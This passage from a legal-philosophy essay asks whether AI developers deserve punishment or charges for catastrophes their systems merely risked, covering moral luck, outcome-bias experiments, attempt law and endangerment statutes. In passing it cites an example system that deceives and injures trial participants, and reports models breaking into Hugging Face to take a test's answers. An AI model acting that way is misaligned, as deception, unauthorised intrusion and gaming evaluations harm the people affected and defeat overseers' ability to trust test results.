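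This argument still allows courts to treat the two companies differently. Enoch and Marmor separate blameworthiness from what they call blame-related reactions, such as punishment and public condemnation, which may also depend on deterrence or on the available evidence. A crash, for example, is some evidence that the driver was more reckless than other drunk drivers. Enoch and Marmor also separate blame from payment. An investor who makes a sound decision and loses her money does not deserve criticism, but she has no right to get the money back. Likewise, a society may make people bear the costs of their risky activities without blaming them. This supports treating Weil's charge as a price, but not as a deserved punishment.

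The criminal law theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that people deserve punishment for choosing to impose a risk that their reasons do not justify, and that any resulting harm adds nothing to what they deserve. Birch made that choice. If Alexander and Ferzan are right, retributivism requires the same punishment for Birch as for Alder, even though Birch's choice did not lead to a catastrophe.

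But these theorists, who are the most willing to punish a risk that came to nothing, would not support all of Weil's proposal. They measure culpability by the risk a person believed he was taking, so they think someone who carelessly failed to notice a danger deserves no punishment. They would therefore refuse to punish many of the developers whom Weil would charge for negligence or under strict liability.

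### The case that they do

Michael Moore, a legal philosopher and leading retributivist, thinks Alder deserves more. He treats people's feelings as part of the evidence for what someone deserves. A reckless driver who kills a child feels much guiltier than one who narrowly misses, and other people would think badly of him if he didn't. A retributivist cannot easily dismiss this evidence, because the belief that a murderer deserves to suffer, even if his suffering does nobody any good, rests on much the same kind of feelings.

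Enoch and Marmor agree that Brian ought to feel worse than Arnold. They suggest this is partly because he cannot be sure how reckless he was, or whether he could have done more to avoid the accident. To remove that doubt, they imagine someone who faces two handles and knows that one will save a hundred people and the other will do nothing, but cannot tell which is which. She pulls the wrong one, and the hundred people die. If she blamed herself, they say, it would not be strange to call her irrational.

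That seems right, but it does not refute Moore's argument. The woman at the handles did nothing wrong, whereas Brian chose to drive drunk. Moore can say that a bad result makes a culpable person deserve more without saying that it makes an innocent person deserve anything. Testing that claim would require a case in which the person is at fault and knows exactly how much. Many people would probably still expect the killer to feel worse in such a case.

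Moore also argues that the appeal to luck has implausible consequences. Suppose a third company, Cedar, had decided to deploy the same system on the same day, but a fire destroyed its data centre the night before. Only luck separates Cedar from Birch. If luck cannot make Alder deserve more punishment than Birch, then it apparently cannot make Birch deserve more than Cedar, and Cedar would deserve a heavy punishment for a system it never switched on. Most people would reject that conclusion, so Moore infers that luck can affect desert.

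Zimmerman accepts that people can be to blame for what they would freely have done. Enoch and Marmor reply that nobody can be certain what a person would have done in other circumstances. But that reply is weak if Cedar's board had signed the order to deploy.

Lewis's distinction works better here. He contrasts the luck of hitting or missing, which doesn't affect how people are or how they act, with luck that does, as when only one of two weak-willed people meets a temptation. Birch and Cedar acted differently, since Birch put the public at risk and Cedar did not, while Alder and Birch differ only in what happened afterwards. A retributivist can therefore ignore results without punishing people for what they would have done. Nagel might still object that neither luck in what people do nor luck in what results should matter. But if luck unavoidably affects what people do, that is hardly a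 reason to let it also affect their punishment through results.

The dispute affects how much punishment Birch deserves, but not whether it deserves any. On both views it deserves some, because it knowingly took an unjustified risk with other people's lives. Moore thinks that causing harm increases what a culpable person deserves, so on his view Birch must deserve less than it would have if the trillion dollars of harm had occurred.

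### Ten identical developers

Weil's charge would not apply to Birch, however, because Birch's system injured nobody, so nobody could sue. Among ten companies exactly like Birch, each with a 10% chance of a near miss, any that had one would owe $20 billion under the formula that divides the expected harm by that chance, and the rest would owe nothing. If the near misses are independent, there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten pays, a 39% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

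This creates a problem for anyone who defends the charge by saying that outcomes do not affect desert. If outcomes don't matter, Birch deserves punishment even though it caused no catastrophe, but the nine companies without a near miss also deserve the same punishment as the company that had one. The difference between them may be trivial. If enough volunteers had come forward in Weil's clinical trial, the same system might have finished it without deceiving or injuring anyone, and the company would have paid nothing.

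The near miss could still be useful as evidence. In practice a court does not know that ten companies are identical, and it can prove what one system would do only because that system did it. Every justice system punishes the offenders it can catch, and a burglar is not excused because other burglars got away.

But the burglar could reasonably complain if a judge gave him ten years instead of one because the police catch only one burglar in ten. Dividing by q, the chance of a near miss, has the same effect. The company pays $18 billion of the $20 billion only because a company in its position would usually pay nothing. No retributivist could say that it deserves to pay that part, since its conduct was no worse than that of the nine companies that paid nothing.

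If the charge were not divided by q, it would be $2 billion, which is easier to defend as a punishment but deters only a tenth as well. Nine equally guilty companies would still pay nothing.

### Whether a penalty lottery is just

Lewis argued that the usual way of punishing attempts is a lottery in disguise. He imagined a court that makes everyone convicted of attempting murder draw a straw, whether or not the victim died. Those who draw a short straw are executed, and the rest go free. The court matches the odds to the risk the victim faced, so someone who exposed a victim to an 80% chance of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Roman commanders similarly punished mutinous units by executing one soldier in ten, chosen by lot.

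Lewis then changed the lottery one step at a time. Officials could hold the draw before the trial, at first in secret and then in public. They could give the winners a short prison sentence, so that people would take the trial seriously even if they knew the defendant had won. They could replace the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, in which a stand-in for the victim lives or dies. Finally, they could let the original crime serve as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the criminal would die, and if the victim lived, the criminal would get the short sentence, which is how the law already treats Dee and Dum. Lewis saw no step that made the lottery more or less just, so he concluded that the present practice is just only if drawing straws is.

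Lewis was unsure whether the lottery is just. Everyone who commits the same crime faces the same odds, and people ordinarily accept a lottery as equal treatment when they have to hand out a burden they cannot divide. But one of two equally guilty people can end up dead while the other goes free, which is about as unequal as treatment can be. Lewis thought that the lottery's defenders were winning the argument, but that truth and justice were somehow on the other side. He wrote about whether the present practice is just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

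Ordinary liability for an AI catastrophe resembles Lewis's last version. The catastrophe serves as the draw, and if it happens, Alder loses everything it has. Weil in effect replaces a 0.2% chance of owing $1 trillion with a 10% chance of owing $20 billion, so developers would owe damages more often but could pay them.

A defender of Weil's charge can borrow much of Lewis's case for the lottery. Ten developers that take the same risk under the same rule face the same odds, and each could have avoided them by not deploying. The winners and losers deserve the same, and the defender can say they also received the same thing, a 10% chance of a $20 billion bill. Lewis notes that courts do not try to equalise how much convicts suffer. If one prisoner catches a disease and another doesn't, nobody thinks their sentences were unequal.

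But Weil's lottery is harder to justify than Lewis's. Lewis's court convicts everyone before the draw takes effect, and Dum goes to prison even though he missed. Under Weil's scheme, the nine companies without a near miss get no punishment and no verdict, so nobody ever tells them or the public that they did wrong. To match Lewis's lottery, a legislature would have to find and penalise those companies too.

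In Lewis's last version, the court also doesn't have to estimate the risk the criminal imposed, which would be nearly impossible. The crime itself serves as the lottery draw, so the criminal automatically runs the same risk as his victim, whether that was 80% or 40%. Weil's scheme is as arbitrary as a lottery, but a jury would still have to estimate every number in his formula.

Unlike an execution, a financial penalty is easy to divide, and Trout's compulsory fee would divide it among all ten companies. The best defence of making one company pay is that the other nine are too hard to find, because a court has little to examine when nothing went wrong. Lewis supports this defence by allowing that people also use lotteries for burdens that are costly to divide. Its strength depends on how much it would cost to inspect all ten companies.

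The companies could also divide the cost by insuring one another. If each paid $2 billion into a pool, the pool would cover one near miss on average, and luck would matter much less. But this is possible only if the law treats the charge as a price. Courts in some states, including California and New York, do not let defendants insure themselves against punitive damages, reasoning that an insured defendant escapes its punishment. So calling the charge a punishment would stop developers from reducing the role of luck, which is what makes the charge look most unjust.

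Lewis also worried that when punishment depends on a lottery, and the draw is whether the crime happens to cause harm, people may think the loser suffers more because he is guiltier, when he is only unluckier. A court that orders one developer to pay $20 billion in "punitive" damages would almost certainly give that impression, even if nine others had behaved just as badly.

### Whether desert rises with expected harm

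Suppose a legislature solved the problem of luck by charging every developer the expected harm of its deployment. Birch's deployment had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so Birch would owe $2 billion. Whether Birch deserves a punishment of that size is still an open question, because a developer whose deployment was certain to cause a $2 billion loss would owe the same amount.

At $10 million a life, a certain loss of $2 billion is equivalent to 200 deaths. Birch took a one-in-500 chance of causing 100,000 deaths, which is also 200 deaths in expectation. Most of us would consider a company little better than a mass murderer if it sold a product knowing that it would kill 200 people. Birch's directors had good reason to expect that nobody would die. They behaved very badly, but the company with the lethal product seems to have behaved worse. Criminal law also generally treats knowingly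 causing a death as more serious than recklessly risking one.

However, a catastrophe that destroyed a country's courts or food supply might be far worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, because the survivors could not recover from it. Someone who knowingly risked that might deserve more blame than multiplying the probability by the number of deaths suggests. Equal expected harm is therefore a poor guide to equal blame, whichever gamble one thinks is worse.

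A developer who takes a greater risk can still deserve more blame. Lewis grants that it is just to punish an attempt more severely when it was more likely to succeed, and in his lottery the chance of drawing the short straw equals the attempt's chance of success. But he concedes that this does not simply measure wickedness, because two equally wicked people may differ in skill or opportunity. He thinks wickedness might seem the better measure for pure retribution, while dangerousness clearly matters more for deterrence. Weil's charge is based on dangerousness, so it would be a hundred times larger for a company that knowingly ran a 2% risk than for one that knowingly ran a 0.02% risk. The first company may well deserve a larger charge, but it is hard to believe that it deserves one a hundred times larger when both were willing to gamble with 100,000 lives.

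It also matters whose estimate of the risk a court uses. Lewis lists four possibilities: the objective chance, the estimate of an observer with excellent instruments, the estimate that would have been reasonable given what the criminal knew, and the criminal's own estimate, however foolish. Weil prefers something close to the reasonable estimate, but he would also count information the developer should have had. Alexander and Ferzan would use the developer's own estimate. If Birch sincerely put the risk at 0.002% when the evidence supported 0.2%, Weil would charge it $2 billion, while Alexander and Ferzan would judge it for knowingly risking $20 million in expected harm.

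The clearest reason to separate desert from expected harm is that the formula doesn't account for why the developer took the risk. Suppose Birch could have removed the danger for $1 million and didn't bother. Suppose also that another company ran the same risk with a system that would save many lives, and could have removed the danger only by spending $5 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion in both cases, but Birch deserves far more blame, and the other company may deserve none. A retributive award would have to depend on what each company could have done to avoid the risk and what it hoped to achieve by running it.

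Dividing by q moves the award even further from what the company deserves. A company with a 10% chance of a near miss would owe $20 billion after one, but with a 50% chance it would owe $4 billion, even if it had made the same choices for the same reasons. A company might deserve blame for a low q if it had deliberately made its failures harder to detect. Otherwise, a low q reflects only how the system happens to fail. A retributivist can agree with Weil that a developer should pay for a catastrophe it merely risked, but cannot accept his method of calculating the amount.

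### What people think when they are asked

Moore's argument relies partly on how people react, and psychologists have tested those reactions. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that people judged how wrong an action was mainly by the agent's beliefs and desires, but when they judged blame and punishment, they also considered whether the agent had caused harm. Kupfer et al. (2026), reviewing this work in *Mental states*, report that people thought an action wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any occurred.

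*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) tested punishment with real money. Its 180 participants played in pairs, with 30 pairs in each of three versions of a game. In the main version, one player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. The selfish die gave that player all the money on four of its six faces, an even split on one and nothing on the last. Of the other two dice, one favoured an even split and the other a generous gift, but any die could produce any result. The second player decided in advance how to respond to each combination of die and result, and could add up to $9 to the first player's money or subtract up to $9 from it.

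Eleven of the 30 second players responded only to the result, and 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die. The other five always added $9. Nobody responded to the choice of die alone. On average, a selfish result cost the first player $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die cost $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one.

About half of the effect in the main game reflected a wish for equal shares rather than blame. In another version, the first player had no control over the result because they had to roll a die that gave all three results equal odds. Second players still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after an even split, presumably to even up the money. The rest of the effect appeared only when the first player had partly controlled the result. The game differs greatly from a trial, since the stakes were $10 and the people who lost money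 also set the penalty.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), suspected that people would react differently if they compared a lucky and an unlucky person directly. In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version she returns to find him dead in the water, and in the other he is standing where she left him. When 196 American participants each read only one version, those who read about the death rated her conduct 0.44 standard deviations more wrong and her deserved punishment 0.79 standard deviations higher.

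Another 95 participants read both versions. Of these, 89% rated the two mothers' actions as equally wrong and 87% rated the mothers as equally blameworthy, but only 64% thought they deserved equal punishment. Kneer and Machery repeated the comparison with 320 people and a story about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead. The figures were 89% for wrongness, 83% for blame and 55% for punishment.

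Most people stop blaming the unlucky person more than the lucky one once they see that only luck separates the two cases, which is awkward for Moore's view. The results give his view some support on punishment, since between 36% and 45% of participants still wanted different punishments when they saw both cases together. Enoch and Marmor could answer that people may favour a harsher punishment for reasons other than blame, such as deterrence, but this does not fit perfectly because participants were asked how much punishment each person "deserves".

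A survey cannot settle who is right, because most people could be making the mistake that Enoch and Marmor describe, or overlooking something that Moore has noticed. But experiments can show that a particular reaction has a suspicious cause, which would be a good reason to give the reaction less weight.

Part of what looks like a belief in moral luck is a mistake about probability caused by hindsight. In another of Kneer and Machery's experiments, with 566 participants, those who read that the child had died put the chance of an accident at 59% on average. Those who read that he was safe put it at 47%, although the mother had done the same thing in both cases. People who thought the accident was more likely also thought the mother should have seen it coming, and so they judged her more harshly.

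In ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń looked for ways to correct the mistake (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, 2023). In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers' houses. Some participants read that a flood then killed a worker and his two children, and others read that no flood came. Asking participants to estimate the chance of a flood before they learned what happened helped only a little. Telling them that an expert witness had put the chance at 5% worked better. Those who read about the deaths then no longer rated the flood as significantly likelier, or the farmer as significantly more negligent, than the other group did. They still wanted a harsher punishment, but the difference was about half as large as before.

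These results bear on Weil's proposal because his jury would estimate the chance of a catastrophe after seeing the system fail. Jurors may overestimate that chance because of the failure, or underestimate it because no catastrophe followed. Expert evidence should help, but more than half of the participants who heard the 5% figure still gave a higher one. Those participants heard only one expert, whom nobody contradicted, while Weil's jurors would hear experts disagree.

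There is little evidence yet on whether people judge AI developers in the same way. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines how people divide causal responsibility among AI systems, their users and their developers, not whether a bad result makes a developer more blameworthy. In *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* (2026), Merz and Terrucha repeated the trembling hand game online with human and AI decision-makers. They found, preliminarily, that people punish mainly according to the result, and that punishment for unintended results does not differ significantly between human and AI decision-makers. If jurors judge developers this way, they will find it natural to punish Alder heavily, but they may be much less willing to order a company whose system did $10 million of harm to pay $20 billion.

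## Attempted and completed crimes as a precedent

In David Lewis's example, Dum shoots at his enemy and misses. He hurts nobody, yet almost any modern court would convict him of attempted murder. If a state may punish Dum even though nobody died, it is unclear why it may not punish an AI developer when no catastrophe happened.

According to the textbook chapter *§ 27.02 General Principles*, the common law, which English judges built up case by case, had no general offence of attempt until 1784. At first, an attempt was only a misdemeanour, or minor offence, however serious the attempted crime. Modern systems punish attempts much more heavily, but they differ on whether to punish an attempt as severely as the completed crime.

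### How four legal systems grade a failure

The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template, and many states have borrowed from it. Section 5.05 grades an attempt the same as the completed crime, except that an attempt at a first-degree felony, the gravest class, counts as a second-degree felony. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* traces this to the drafters' interest in how dangerous an offender has shown himself to be. On that view, Dum needs the state's attention about as much as Dee does, because one bad shot is a poor guide to what he will do next. Hawaii adopted a similar rule, and the official commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972) listed murder as the only exception.

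California's *Penal Code section 664* generally halves the prison term for an attempt, and halves any maximum fine. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* generally allows the same penalties for an attempt as for the completed crime. Germany's Criminal Code, which the University of Nottingham's *Attempt* gives in English, lets the court decide whether to punish an attempt more leniently. If it does, the maximum prison term falls by a quarter.

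If a crime carries a maximum sentence of ten years, an attempt could bring up to ten years under the Model Penal Code or in England, and up to five in California. In Germany, the maximum would be ten years or seven and a half, depending on whether the court grants a reduction.

All four treat murder as a special case. Under the Model Penal Code, the ordinary maximum is life for murder and ten years for attempted murder. English judges must give a murderer a life sentence, but for attempted murder life is only the maximum. For attempted murder, a German court can replace the life sentence with as little as three years. California does not apply its half-term rule to attempted premeditated murder, which carries life with the possibility of parole. An attempt at any other crime punishable by life or death generally carries five, seven or nine years there.

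None of these rules sets the penalty the way Weil does, by multiplying the harm by its probability. In California, someone who attempts a robbery gets half the term for a completed one, however likely the attempt was to succeed.

### Why failed crimes often get a discount

The simplest reason to punish attempts less than completed crimes is that a failed crime does less harm, which matters if outcomes affect what people deserve. The drafters of the Model Penal Code were not persuaded. *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law* (Cahill, 2007) reports that their commentary criticised "grading by fortuity", or letting luck determine how serious an offence is. They still kept a heavier penalty for killing someone than for recklessly risking a death, partly because they believed the public was deeply convinced that the two differ.

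Sanford Kadish, a criminal law scholar, rejected the difference in punishment between attempted and completed crimes in *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw* (1994). One of his examples was Russian roulette. The person who pulls the trigger has no control over whether a bullet is in the chamber, so Kadish thought the shooter's liability should not depend on it.

Courts may also know less about a person who failed. If police stop a man as he leaves a pharmacy with poison, they cannot be sure that he would have used it. This uncertainty is a good reason to be lenient with people whom the police interrupt early, but it gives little reason to be lenient with Dum, who had already fired.

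The eighteenth-century Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria defended lighter penalties for attempts on more practical grounds, arguing that they give offenders an incentive to stop. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, answered that the law need not reduce the penalty for everyone who fails. It can excuse people who give up voluntarily and still punish in full those whom somebody else stops. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, exempts from punishment anyone who completely and voluntarily abandons an attempt. Even if someone who fires and misses already faces the full penalty, a court could deter a second shot by adding to the sentence for it.

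Weil's scheme already has something like a reward for abandoning a dangerous project. A developer that notices a danger and withdraws its system before anyone gets hurt owes nothing, because nobody can sue. But after a near miss, the jury judges the risk as it stood at deployment, so switching the system off promptly would not reduce the damages for the risk already taken.

### The economic case for punishing attempts

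Shavell mainly argues that punishing failed attempts is a cheap way to make punishment more likely. Suppose that half of all poisoners succeed, and that the police catch 40% of poisoners whether or not the victim dies. If courts punish only those who succeed, someone planning a poisoning faces a 20% chance of punishment. If courts also punish those who fail, the chance doubles to 40%. The extra cost is modest because police looking for killers will also find people who tried and failed to kill.

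A legislature could instead double the penalty for poisonings that succeed, unless the penalty is already life imprisonment. But very heavy penalties have disadvantages. For example, a kidnapper who already faces the maximum penalty has no legal incentive to spare his victim.

The same reasoning supports making AI developers pay for near misses, because a developer's assets cap what it can pay for a catastrophe, much as life imprisonment caps the poisoner's penalty. Ordinary torts do not usually present this problem. Careless drivers or their insurers, for example, can generally pay for the injuries they cause, so there is less need to make careless drivers pay when they hit nobody.

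Shavell also argues that if a court knew exactly how dangerous an act was, it could impose the same sanction whether or not harm followed. When the court knows less, the absence of harm may be evidence that the act was less dangerous, which would justify a lower sanction. For example, a poisoner whose victim survives may have used too small a dose. Similarly, a jury might treat a mild near miss as some evidence that the AI system could never have done much worse.

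However, Shavell counts any potentially harmful activity as an attempt, a much broader definition than criminal courts use. Releasing a risky AI system is an attempt in his sense even if the developer dreads the harm. So his theory covers AI developers, but only because it leaves out the intent that criminal law requires for an attempt. Someone who accepts the theory already has a reason to charge developers, and gains little by comparing them to Dum.

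### What an attempt requires

Under the California Penal Code, an attempt requires "a specific intent to commit the crime" and a direct but ineffectual act towards committing it. Dum meant to kill, but no AI developer is known to have meant to cause a catastrophe.

Economists can treat intent mostly as evidence, since someone who wants a person dead will probably aim carefully, try to avoid capture and be hard to deter. For many retributivists, though, the intention is part of what makes the failed act wrong. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe argues in *Attempts* (2010) that if the state may punish people for doing something, it may also punish them for trying to do it. But he holds that people try to commit a crime only if their intentions commit them to everything the crime consists of. The company in Weil's clinical trial intended to deploy a system and test a drug, and it could have carried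 out that intention completely without any catastrophe.

The two cases differ in what would have counted as success. Dum's plan failed because his enemy lived. A developer's plan fails when its system starts deceiving people, and a catastrophe would be a far worse failure. So when the catastrophe doesn't happen, the developer has not failed at anything it was trying to do.

The intention also explains why an attempt can be a crime even when it creates little risk. Suppose Dum had fired from so far away that he had only a 0.2% chance of hitting his enemy, the same as the public's chance of disaster in Weil's example. He would still be guilty of attempted murder. He would probably be guilty even if he had shot a dummy that he mistook for his enemy and put nobody in danger. The law of attempts therefore cannot show that a 0.2% risk is enough to justify punishment when nobody intended the harm.

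The law of attempts is also a poor guide to the size of the charge. Suppose a legislature set a fine of $1 trillion for deliberately causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Under California's rule, someone who tried and failed could owe as much as $500 billion, whereas the developer in Weil's example would owe $2 billion. Half the full fine may suit a would-be mass murderer, but it would be far too high for a company that ran a small risk of a catastrophe it hoped to avoid.

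The Model Penal Code slightly relaxes the requirement of purpose by also accepting a belief that the harm will occur. A man who tries to blow up a building because he wants it gone, believing that the people inside will die, is guilty of attempted murder if his bomb is defective. But a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% believes that catastrophe almost certainly will not happen.

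### Whether anyone can attempt a reckless crime

Recklessness is closer to what a developer might be guilty of. Most American states make it a crime to kill someone recklessly, and nearly all have a general law against attempting crimes. Cahill asked why the two do not combine into a crime of attempted reckless homicide. Colorado was the only state whose courts had clearly recognised such a crime. In 1995 the Hawaii Supreme Court described the decisions rejecting attempted involuntary manslaughter as "legion".

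The main objection is that "attempting" means trying, and nobody tries to bring about a result that he merely knows might happen. Many statutes adopt this meaning. Cahill counted 20 states that required intent for every part of the attempted crime. But he thought it odd to decide who deserves punishment by the ordinary meaning of a word, since a legislature could call the offence something else.

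Cahill's argument begins with two people who each take a reckless risk. One creates a 20% chance of death and kills somebody, while the other creates a 75% chance and, by luck, kills nobody. The first is guilty of a serious crime, but unless the law recognizes attempted reckless homicide or some substitute, the second may be guilty of nothing. Cahill also sees little moral difference between a bomber who is practically certain that a building is occupied and one who thinks it may well be and does not care enough to check. Yet if neither bomb kills anyone, only the first bomber is guilty of attempted murder.

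Critics feared that the new crime would cover everyone who drove too fast, or a drunk person who had only just put the key in the ignition. Cahill replied that for every crime, including murder, courts have trouble deciding when preparation becomes an attempt. The 16 appellate cases he found in Colorado were reassuring, because all of them involved people who had already done the dangerous thing, including ten shootings and four stabbings. A developer that has released its system has likewise gone well beyond preparation.

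Critics also worried that the crime would lead to another, attempted felony murder. Felony murder makes people guilty of murder if someone dies while they are committing certain serious crimes, even if they meant no harm, and critics thought every armed robber might become guilty of attempting it. Cahill would avoid this by requiring at least recklessness for any attempt, though he thought the real problem was felony murder itself.

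Cahill found at least 16 states whose statutes did not clearly rule out attempted reckless homicide. In the nine states that followed the Model Penal Code, this was apparently an accident of drafting, and the crime would cover very few cases. Under the code, the defendant must have the purpose of causing the death but need only be reckless about whether the victim is a human being. A hunter who shoots to kill, knowing that his target might be a person, could therefore be guilty of attempted reckless homicide if he misses.

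The legal philosopher R. A. Duff reached the same result deliberately. He compared the hunter with someone who dynamites a building, knowing that the blast might kill people nearby. If the hunter's target is a person and he misses, Duff would convict him of attempted manslaughter, because he tried to kill what was in fact a human being. Duff would acquit the dynamiter of that crime, even if the dynamiter created a greater risk. For Duff, an attempt is an attack, and the dynamiter attacks nobody, so his neighbours can complain that he might have killed them but not that he tried to.

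Cahill could not see why the distinction between attacking people and endangering them should matter, and doubted that the neighbours would care about it. But Duff claims only that endangering people is a different kind of wrong from attacking them, not that it is less serious. An AI developer is plainly like the dynamiter, because it isn't trying to cause a catastrophe.

Cahill notes that Scotland, South Africa, West Germany and some Canadian provinces have gone further, at various times recognising attempted reckless homicide or an equivalent. German courts do this by treating people as intending a death if they foresee it as a real possibility and accept it. People who see the same danger but seriously trust that nobody will die are only negligent, and German law does not recognise a negligent attempt. A developer that honestly relied on its safeguards would probably be only negligent,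 while one whose internal messages showed that it had accepted the possibility of mass death might be treated as intending it.

Even Colorado's rule would cover only part of what Weil wants. A prosecutor would have to prove recklessness, which requires a substantial risk of death. Cahill suggests that a risk as low as 10% might be substantial, which is 50 times the risk in Weil's example. But a jury might accept a much smaller probability when 100,000 lives were at stake. A Colorado appeals court has also refused to recognise attempted criminally negligent homicide, so a developer that should have noticed the danger but didn't would not be guilty of an attempt. Neither would one that took every reasonable precaution, though Weil would charge both.

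The law of attempts is a good answer to the view that the state may never punish people for harm that did not happen. Courts routinely punish attempts, often less severely than completed crimes, but almost always because the offender intended or expected the harm. American legislatures that wanted to punish reckless endangerment have mostly created separate crimes for it, which are a much closer precedent for charging an AI developer.

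## Crimes of endangerment and how they would apply to AI development

Someone commits an endangerment offence by creating a danger, even if no harm follows and they never wanted any. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, it is a crime to recklessly do something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. Someone who fires a rifle across a crowded park for fun and hits nobody is guilty, even though he wasn't aiming at anyone. A developer that releases a dangerous AI system is much more like him than like Dum, who was trying to kill.

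### What a prosecutor has to prove

The code makes endangerment a misdemeanour. If the rifleman's bullet kills somebody, he is guilty of manslaughter, a second-degree felony, even though his act and state of mind are the same as if nobody had died. Similarly, recklessly causing a catastrophe is a third-degree felony, while recklessly risking one is a misdemeanour under section 220.2. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, suspects that the drafters made these distinctions out of concern for public opinion, since they disliked grading offences by luck.

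New York has two grades of reckless endangerment. According to FindLaw's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree*, the lesser offence requires a substantial risk of serious physical injury and is a class A misdemeanour. The greater offence, under the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, requires a grave risk of death and circumstances that show "a depraved indifference to human life". It is a class D felony, with a maximum of seven years in prison. A prosecutor would struggle to prove depraved indifference against a company that spends heavily on safety, even if it spends the money badly.

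Pennsylvania adopted the code's catastrophe offence but graded it more severely. The statute, as given in FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*, makes it a second-degree felony to cause a catastrophe recklessly and a third-degree felony to risk one. The maximum prison terms are ten and seven years respectively. The statute's list of dangerous means includes explosion, flood, poison gas and radioactive material, and ends with any other means of causing "potentially widespread injury or damage". A prosecutor could argue that this last phrase covers an AI system capable of helping terrorists release a pathogen, though the drafters were presumably not thinking of software.

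Pennsylvania also punishes people whose actions threaten a catastrophe if they then knowingly or recklessly fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is only a second-degree misdemeanour, according to PocketLaw's *Failure to prevent catastrophe*, but it would give a developer some reason to switch off a dangerous system promptly. Under Weil's scheme, doing so would not reduce the award for a near miss.

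New Jersey makes it a crime to recklessly create a risk of widespread injury or damage, "even if no such injury or damage occurs". A model jury instruction, New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), sets a fairly low threshold for the harm risked: serious injury to five people, or damage to five homes or to a building that would normally hold 25 people. An AI system that could shut down a hospital's equipment might create such a risk, but one that could destroy a trillion dollars' worth of financial records might not if it wouldn't seriously injure anyone or damage any buildings.

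A company can in principle commit crimes of endangerment, because the *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include a corporation where relevant.

### How serious a catastrophe has to be

Pennsylvania's courts have set a higher threshold than New Jersey's. Donald Martinez, a member of the armed forces, set off a hand grenade simulator in a hallway of Bedford High School while school was in session. The principal and a teacher were about 30 feet away in another hallway, and the principal said the blast had permanently damaged his hearing. In *Commonwealth v. Martinez* (1980), Judge Van Horn dismissed the charge of risking a catastrophe because the evidence did not show that the device could have caused injury or damage widespread enough to count as one, but allowed the charge of reckless endangerment, a second-degree misdemeanour, to go ahead.

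In a later Pennsylvania case, a man grew 31 marijuana plants in his bedroom closet, and a fire marshal called the arrangement an extreme fire hazard. An appeals court reversed the man's conviction for risking a catastrophe. It found that a fire would have endangered only him and the house, where nobody else was living, and that he had not been reckless, partly because he used a fluorescent lamp that gave off no heat and tended the plants twice a day.

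The disaster in Weil's clinical trial example, which would be as bad as 100,000 deaths, would easily count as a catastrophe, but it would be difficult to prove that a particular AI system could have caused it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and took the answers to a test, which shows that they could hack a company but not that they could have done anything comparable to a flood or a release of poison gas. The fire marshal's evidence in the marijuana case was not enough even though he had investigated at least 4,500 fires and explosions, and no expert has ever investigated an AI catastrophe.

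A prosecutor would have to argue by comparison. Few people would doubt that a builder who uses substandard steel in a bridge endangers those who will cross it, even if the bridge is still standing. But that judgment draws on past collapses and on engineers' knowledge of how much weight a beam can bear. Calling an AI company's work substandard would require some agreement about what good work looks like.

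### British fines for exposing people to risk

British workplace law requires less of prosecutors, who do not have to prove recklessness under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. That section requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks.

In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, where two cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. The court rejected this argument because it understood "risks" to mean the possibility of danger.

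The risk still has to be real. In 2008 the same court overturned the conviction of a headmaster whose young pupil had died after falling from playground steps, saying that the prosecution must prove more than a hypothetical or fanciful risk. An AI developer might argue that the risk of human extinction is fanciful, but this would be less convincing from a company whose chief executive had warned of it.

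The size of a British fine depends largely on the danger. Judges in England and Wales follow a guideline from the Sentencing Council, which stresses that the offence lies in creating a risk and requires no proof of harm. They first choose one of four categories according to how serious the possible harm was and how likely it was to happen. They then consider the company's culpability and annual turnover. The most serious level of harm includes death and disabilities that leave someone dependent on care for life. Before a revision in June 2025, the starting points for a large company that risked harm at this level were as follows:

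| Likelihood of the harm | Low culpability | Medium culpability | High culpability | Very high culpability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | £35,000 | £300,000 | £540,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Medium | £100,000 | £600,000 | £1,100,000 | £2,000,000 |
| High | £300,000 | £1,300,000 | £2,400,000 | £4,000,000 |

A judge can raise the category if the company endangered many people or actually hurt someone. The highest range of fines ends at £10 million, but the law sets no maximum, and judges may exceed that range for companies with a turnover far above £50 million. The British Safety Council's *Updated sentencing guidelines could see fines 'significantly increase'* quotes a lawyer who thought the 2025 revision could substantially raise the starting points for such companies.

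In this table, culpability affects the starting point more than likelihood does. At medium culpability, going from a low to a high likelihood of death multiplies the starting point by a little over four. Going from low to very high culpability multiplies it by at least 13, whatever the likelihood. Weil's formula, by contrast, includes probability but not culpability.

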